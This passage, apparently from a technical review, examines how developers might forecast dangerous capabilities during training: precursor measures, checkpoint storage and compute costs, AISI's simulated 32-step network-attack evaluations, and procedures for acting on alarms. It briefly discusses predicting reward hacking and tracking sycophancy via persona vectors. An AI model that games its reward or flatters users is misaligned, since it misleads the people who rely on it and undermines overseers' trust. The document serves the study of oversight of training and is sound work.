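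Hu and colleagues picture reasoning as a walk through a network of states, from a question to its answer. Training strengthens the steps that lead to correct answers. When two problems need the same next step from a shared state, their paths merge. When they need different steps, one step usually becomes dominant, and the model may forget how to solve the other problem. They argue that the surviving paths form an inverse tree, in which many routes join on the way to an answer.

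Most of the direct evidence comes from a toy model with no neural network, in which training changes only the probabilities of moving between 800 states. Accuracy on individual problems jumped late in training, and the variance in the length of the sampled paths peaked at the same time. Hu and colleagues treat accuracy as the order parameter and relate the variance to a physical system's susceptibility. They compare the peak in variance to the peak in liquid helium's specific heat at the temperature where helium becomes a superfluid.

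The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a mixture of successes and failures can produce such a peak without a phase transition. Suppose every failed path runs to the 20-step limit and every successful one takes 8 steps. If a share p of the paths succeeds, the variance is p(1 − p) × 12²:

| Share of paths that succeed | Variance in length |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 50% | 36 |
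| 90% | 13 |

The variance peaks at 50% accuracy, however quickly or slowly accuracy rises. In this example, it gives no information beyond the success rate. A magnet's susceptibility, by contrast, rises before its magnetisation does.

Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring internal structure in a transformer with 14,000 parameters that learned to solve a sliding puzzle. They grouped decision points from which the model would behave the same way in future, and calculated

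compression = 1 − (number of groups / number of decision points)

If 1,000 decision points fall into 200 groups, the compression is 0.8. Compression fell while the model was learning quickly, then recovered and levelled off as the success rate continued to rise slowly. This pattern may indicate a change in how the model solves the puzzle, but it did not precede the main improvement. Calculating compression requires listing the model's possible future actions, which is not feasible for a large language model.

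During training, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters followed the same pattern as the two smaller systems. Its reward rose quickly and then slowly, while its correct answers first became shorter and then longer. These measurements of behaviour don't directly show a tree forming inside the model. The model had already learned reasoning from a larger model's outputs, so the experiment did not show reasoning appearing for the first time.

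One experiment suggests that the language model's state changes during the run. Brief supervised fine-tuning around step 100 improved results when the model could make many attempts at each problem. A similar intervention at step 400 made performance drop sharply, though it later recovered. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and say the data were the same. But their appendix describes different selections of examples for the two interventions, so the experiment does not isolate timing. In the toy model, the intervention that caused forgetting was also stronger than the one that helped.

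The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar two-stage pattern in other studies, with basic skills improving before reasoning does, but describes the finer details as largely unexplored. It also cites Cai and colleagues, who studied the difference between a model's current weights and its weights before reinforcement learning. The strongest component of this difference accounted for almost all the gain in reasoning and changed linearly during training. A developer could extrapolate this trend, but would still need to know at what point a particular ability appears.

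Another way to follow a run is to track features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one sparse autoencoder on activations from the base model and all later checkpoints together, then keeps it fixed, so each feature refers to the same direction at every step. As with a crosscoder, a developer using this method during a run would have to keep updating the autoencoder to catch new features. The study records activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write its solution, so it might miss structure that becomes active only partway through the reasoning.

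### Forecasting the effects before training starts

A developer may be able to predict some effects of fine-tuning from the base model alone. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang et al., ICLR 2026) introduces a transferability score that estimates how much fine-tuning on one subject will change performance in others.

The method relies on a similarity between learning from examples in a prompt and learning from them in training. The researchers put two worked solutions from the fine-tuning data in the prompt and found the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that changed most. When they then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, 57 of these were among the 100 features that actually changed most. The score for another subject is

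score = average of Σ (h_j with examples − h_j without examples)²

where h_j is the strength of feature j on a question from that subject, the examples also come from that subject, and the sum runs over the 100 features. A high score means that the subject makes heavy use of features that fine-tuning is likely to change.

They tested the score by fine-tuning three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 817 mathematical problems, then measuring the change in their performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The correlation between the score and the size of the change was above 0.75 for all three models. For Qwen, it was 0.77 after fine-tuning on code and 0.71 after fine-tuning on conversations about health. The mathematics tests used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to make a correlation higher than it would be across all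 subjects.

The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction. Fine-tuning on mathematics made the models worse at most subjects:

| Subject | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −12.0 | −9.8 | −9.3 |
| Chemistry | −5.4 | −6.4 | −0.6 |
| Physics | −5.7 | −5.2 | −0.5 |
| Law | −3.7 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Mathematics | −0.9 | −2.9 | +1.4 |

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the changes directly from activations, and its predictions had no meaningful correlation with the results. The internal score clearly predicts better than the probe, but a forecaster could also use the results of fine-tuning another model. Across the 13 subjects with published figures for both Llama and Qwen, the sizes of the changes in the two models have a correlation of about 0.77. Someone who had already fine-tuned Llama on these data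 could therefore have predicted the effects on Qwen about as well as the score did, without examining Qwen's internals. Much of this correlation comes from engineering, the subject where both models had their largest losses. The internal score would be more useful for a new dataset on which no other model has been fine-tuned.

The score worked poorly for reinforcement learning. When the researchers calculated it before training Qwen to solve mathematical problems this way, it correlated only weakly with the later changes. The worked solutions in the prompt were a poor guide to which features would change, perhaps because reinforcement learning does not train the model to copy given solutions. The correlation became strong when the researchers used the features that had changed, but those are known only after training, when the score can save a developer from testing the model in every subject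 but can no longer forecast the effects of training.

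## Running the measures on a frontier training run

Frontier training runs produce the most capable models of their time. A laboratory does only one full-size run for each model, so it has to plan before training begins how it will use an internal measure, starting with how often to save checkpoints.

### Saving enough checkpoints

An alarm gives warning only if the laboratory takes a reading after the precursor passes its threshold and before the capability appears. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the previous-token head set off the alarm. Pythia's earliest public checkpoints each come at twice the step of the one before, so the chance that one falls between the alarm and induction is log 1.19/log 2, or about 25%. Otherwise, the first checkpoint to show the precursor would already show the capability.

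To get four readings in that interval, the laboratory would have to save each checkpoint at a step number about 4.4% higher than the last, because 1.044⁴ ≈ 1.19. This takes about 167 checkpoints from step 100 to step 143,000, where Pythia's training ends. Pythia has 154, so the total would be similar, but more of them would have to come early in training.

The warning before some transitions is much shorter. In Lin and Wang's parity-matching runs, for example, restricted loss fell only just before the test loss. If the lead is 1% of the time to the event, taking four readings within that lead requires about 2,900 checkpoints over the same range of steps.

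At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, so 167 checkpoints take up 334 terabytes and 2,900 take up 5,800. To restart training from a checkpoint, the laboratory also needs the optimiser's running averages, which typically bring the total to about 14 bytes per parameter, or 2,300 terabytes for 167 checkpoints.

A laboratory could save storage space by measuring the model as it trains and keeping only the results, but researchers couldn't then try new measures on the discarded checkpoints. They would often need to, because they usually find precursors by working backwards from a finished model.

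### What each reading would cost

Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor (GPU) to estimate the local learning coefficient once for Pythia-6.9B. They ran 4 sampling chains of 100 steps each, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 26 million tokens in total.

Counting arithmetic operations gives an estimate of the compute that other measures require. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training it takes about 6. The estimates below assume that a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

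A researcher could score every attention head in a model by running 100,000 tokens of repeated random text through it. For Pythia-6.9B, this requires 2 × 6.9 billion × 100,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take about 3.5 seconds. Howe trained and measured 118 small language models on a single RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card.

A sparse autoencoder needs much more text. Suppose it trains on a billion tokens and learns 131,072 features at one layer of Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 activations per token. The autoencoder's two matrices contain 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 1.07 billion weights. Each token takes 2 × 6.9 billion operations to run the language model and 6 × 1.07 billion to train the autoencoder, about 20 billion in all. A billion tokens take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which take 14 hours.

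Training Pythia-6.9B takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens), or about 8,600 GPU-hours at the same speed.

| Measure | Tokens per reading | Time per reading | Time for 167 readings | Share of Pythia-6.9B's training | Share of a run on 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all attention heads | 100,000 | 3.5 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.002% | Below 0.0001% |
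| Local learning coefficient | 26 million | 3.5 hours | 585 hours | 7% | 0.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 1 billion | 14 hours | 2,300 hours | 27% | 0.4% |

The last column applies to models of roughly any size, because the compute needed for training and for measurement both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. This assumes that a larger model needs no more text per reading. If an autoencoder needed 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, its share would rise to 4%.

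The 585 hours are far fewer than the 4,600 TPU-hours that Hoogland and colleagues' running times imply for a model of this size, but the two figures are for different processors, amounts of sampling and numbers of checkpoints. Estimating the coefficient takes little compute for small models. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), it took about one TPU-hour per training run.

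A crosscoder for all 167 checkpoints would process as much text per checkpoint as separate autoencoders, but it would have to hold an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint in memory at once. With as many features as each autoencoder, it would have about 179 billion weights, 26 times as many as Pythia-6.9B. A laboratory would probably have to compare a few checkpoints at a time.

None of the three measures is therefore too expensive to use. A more serious problem is that nobody can check the value of the local learning coefficient in a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and consider these estimates unrealistic. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares several estimators with exact values, but only in deep linear networks (which have no nonlinear functions between layers) of up to about 100 million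 parameters. Samplers that adapt their step sizes during the run performed best there.

Even a correct value might not help find transitions. In Pythia models with more than 70 million parameters, the estimated coefficient rose smoothly throughout training, without the plateaus that marked stages in much smaller models.

### Capabilities without a known precursor

The measure that takes the least compute, a score for attention heads, is useful only to someone who knows which heads to look for. For induction, researchers can look for the previous-token head, but they know of no comparable structure for carrying out research or attacking a computer network autonomously. Howe lists this lack of known structures first among the obstacles to using the forecasts on frontier models, and Sharkey and colleagues include early signatures of emergent capabilities among the field's open questions.

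The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test that shows how different such a capability is from induction. The model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

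Such a jump may not need a new circuit. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that had a 0.93 probability of completing each one would finish 10% of its attempts, and a model with a probability of 0.963 would finish 30%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can get stuck on one of them, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that often succeeds. If many unrelated improvements add up to that gain, there may be no single structure that forms beforehand.

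A laboratory could divide network attacks into skills such as finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and keeping track of a plan, then look for a precursor of each skill and combine them. This would turn one hard problem into several smaller ones, but researchers would still have to find the precursors. If they divided the skills further, until they reached ones with known circuits, such as copying, they would be measuring structures that form very early in training and exist in any capable model.

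A model can also have the separate skills without being able to combine them. AISI tests individual skills with capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges but finished only 30% of its attempts on the network.

It is also hard to tell which skill is holding a model back. In AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, the target is an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before it needed any skill with industrial equipment. A forecast based on that skill would have missed what was stopping the model.

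Errors also accumulate when researchers combine forecasts. If the forecast intervals for five sub-skills each have a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that models sometimes learn a composite task before they have learned all its sub-skills.

Generic measures, such as the local learning coefficient and the training loss, don't require a list of skills. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that researchers might find the loss at which whole classes of capability, such as advanced reasoning or strategic planning, tend to appear. Developers could then prepare tests before a run reached that loss.

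That would be useful for later models, but the first model to reach a new class of capability would have no known threshold. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds have the same limitation. Loss on training text may also be a poor predictor of skills that a model gains mainly in post-training.

A change in a generic measure doesn't show what the model has learned. If 50 such changes occurred during a run and two of them preceded a dangerous capability, a laboratory that paused training after each change would pause unnecessarily 48 times. It could still use the changes to decide when to run its behavioural tests, because an unnecessary test costs much less than an unnecessary pause.

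There is some evidence that general diagnostics can predict a particular failure. In a 2026 study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, cited by Barez and colleagues, Abahana and colleagues used signals such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the outputs to predict reward hacking. Their predictor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, meaning it would rank a random case that led to reward hacking above a random case that didn't 82% of the time. But reward hacking has a recognisable pattern, in which the reward rises while users find the answers worse, and a new research skill may not have one.

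Researchers could train many small models and look for internal quantities that change before a capability appears. The main difficulty is that small models can't carry out a 32-step attack, so there would be no transition to study. Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make some abilities appear in smaller models, and researchers could look for what changes inside the models beforehand. But a model might learn a different mechanism from a concentrated set of examples than from ordinary pretraining.

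A broad search also produces chance findings. Among 10,000 features with no connection to a capability, about 10 would pass a statistical test with a 1 in 1,000 false-positive rate. Researchers would have to check each candidate on new runs, then show that larger models use the same structure.

A laboratory could instead search its own large runs. Once a finished model passed the network test, researchers could search its saved checkpoints for structures that formed before the capability, then test those structures on the next model. They would be studying the real capability at the right scale, but each generation of models would supply only one example. After three generations, a candidate that had appeared first every time would be supported by only three successes and no blocked runs.

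### Gains that leave the weights unchanged

Even a perfect precursor would miss improvements made after training. A measure computed from the weights has the same value whether the model answers in one sentence or works for a day with access to a computer. Developers can improve the model's results by letting it generate more tokens, or by giving it new tools or better scaffolding (the program that runs the model in a loop, passes it the results of its actions and manages its memory).

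AISI's *More compute, more capability* indicates how large the last effect can be. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model finished the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Someone who tested only at 10 million could have mistaken the effect of a later budget increase for a new capability in the model.

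Some of the gain comes from making more attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. Some also comes from making a single attempt longer, which lets the model notice mistakes and try something else. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. The effect depends on the task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

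The weights still affect how much a model can gain from a larger token budget. AISI found that newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones. An internal measure might therefore predict how steeply performance would rise with the budget, but AISI measured the difference only by testing the models, not by examining their internals. It is also developing ways to predict performance at large budgets from cheaper tests, and these wouldn't require access to the weights.

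### Calibrating when there is only one full-size run

A laboratory that had found a promising precursor would still need other runs to learn how long the capability takes to follow and how often the precursor gives a false alarm. Suppose it trains 30 small models that gain the capability and 59 that are blocked from gaining it, since 59 are needed to show a false-alarm rate below 5%. Together, the 89 models would use about 9% as much compute as the main run if each used a thousandth as much, and 89% if each used a hundredth.

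The laboratory could save compute by branching runs from a shared checkpoint and changing one factor in each. According to Barez and colleagues, Frankle and colleagues found that branches that start early can reach different solutions, while later ones tend to reach closely connected solutions even if the data is shuffled differently. Late branches would therefore make the capability's timing look more predictable than it is across independent seeds.

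Blocked runs for a dangerous capability are already feasible at a moderate scale. In work that Barez and colleagues cite, O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different data filters. The filtering kept the models from acquiring knowledge used as a proxy for biological-weapons expertise. Its purpose was to make the models safer, but researchers could also use such models to check whether an alarm goes off when a model never acquires the knowledge. At the speed assumed above, training each model would take about 16,000 GPU-hours.

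But filtered models can differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of what remains. So an alarm might stay silent in a filtered model because of a side effect of the filter. Howe also recommends blocked runs in which the precursor is useful for something else, because the original alarm failed in such runs.

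The calibration may not hold for the whole main run. If the developer changes the learning rate or batch size partway through, the time between alarm and event can change too. Howe advises fixing the rule before monitoring begins and testing it again after any change that could affect the pace of learning.

### How evaluators find capability jumps now

AISI finds jumps by testing models on tasks, and it anticipates future ones by extrapolating from earlier results. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

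The tests were also becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept that limit partly because success rates without it were too high to estimate a time horizon.

Evaluators can also miss changes between versions of one model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and the previously unsolved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase on the 32-step attack is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that large gains don't always require a new release.

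A laboratory could run this kind of test throughout training. Ten attempts with 100 million tokens each would use a billion tokens per checkpoint, the same number as in the autoencoder estimate. Ordinary testing at every checkpoint is therefore a realistic alternative to an internal measure, and it does not require a precursor.

Testing checkpoints for a capability works less well before post-training. A model that has learned only to continue text may be unable to use tools or follow a long plan, even if it already has much of the necessary knowledge. The laboratory would have to fine-tune each checkpoint briefly before testing it, and a failure might reflect poor fine-tuning. An internal measure that worked without this fine-tuning would be most valuable at this stage.

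### Responding to an alarm

Barez and colleagues describe how a laboratory could act on a measurement while training continues:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint.
2. Set its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene when it does, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Test the model again to confirm that the intervention worked and that the capability doesn't return with further training.

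They know of no published system that does all of this at scale, although researchers have demonstrated individual steps.

The laboratory has to prepare its response before an alarm goes off, because the warning may be short. Suppose training runs at a constant pace for 90 days and an alarm goes off on day 50. Howe's multipliers of 1.11 to 1.36 would place the capability between day 56 and day 68, which would give the laboratory at least six days to run further tests, improve its security or stop training. However, the multipliers were calibrated on induction in small models and may not apply to a frontier run.

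A developer using these measures would have to expect false alarms. If it monitored 20 capabilities with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, and the errors were independent, a run in which none of the capabilities appeared would have a 64% chance of at least one alarm. Stopping for every alarm would be hard to sustain. A more practical policy would be to run extra tests after an alarm and stop only if those tests or a separate measure confirmed it.

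According to Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) have come closest to the full procedure, but they studied character traits, not abilities, and only in fine-tuning. They track how far a model's activations move along the persona vector for a trait such as sycophancy. This movement correlates strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. They can also use the vector before training to flag examples likely to cause the trait, and steer along it during fine-tuning to limit how much of the trait the model acquires.

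For abilities learned in pretraining, the main intervention so far is to filter the data. O'Brien and colleagues found it hard to teach their filtered models the missing knowledge afterwards, whereas removing knowledge after training may only hide it. But a laboratory that waits for a measure to raise an alarm has already trained on some of the relevant text, so it would have to return to an earlier checkpoint. It would also need to know which text to remove, and Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods for tracing an ability to its training data are reliable enough.

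The final test should measure the capability itself as well as the precursor. Other attention heads can perform the function of a suppressed one, as in Singh and colleagues' network, so a model could still learn the capability another way even if its precursor score fell.
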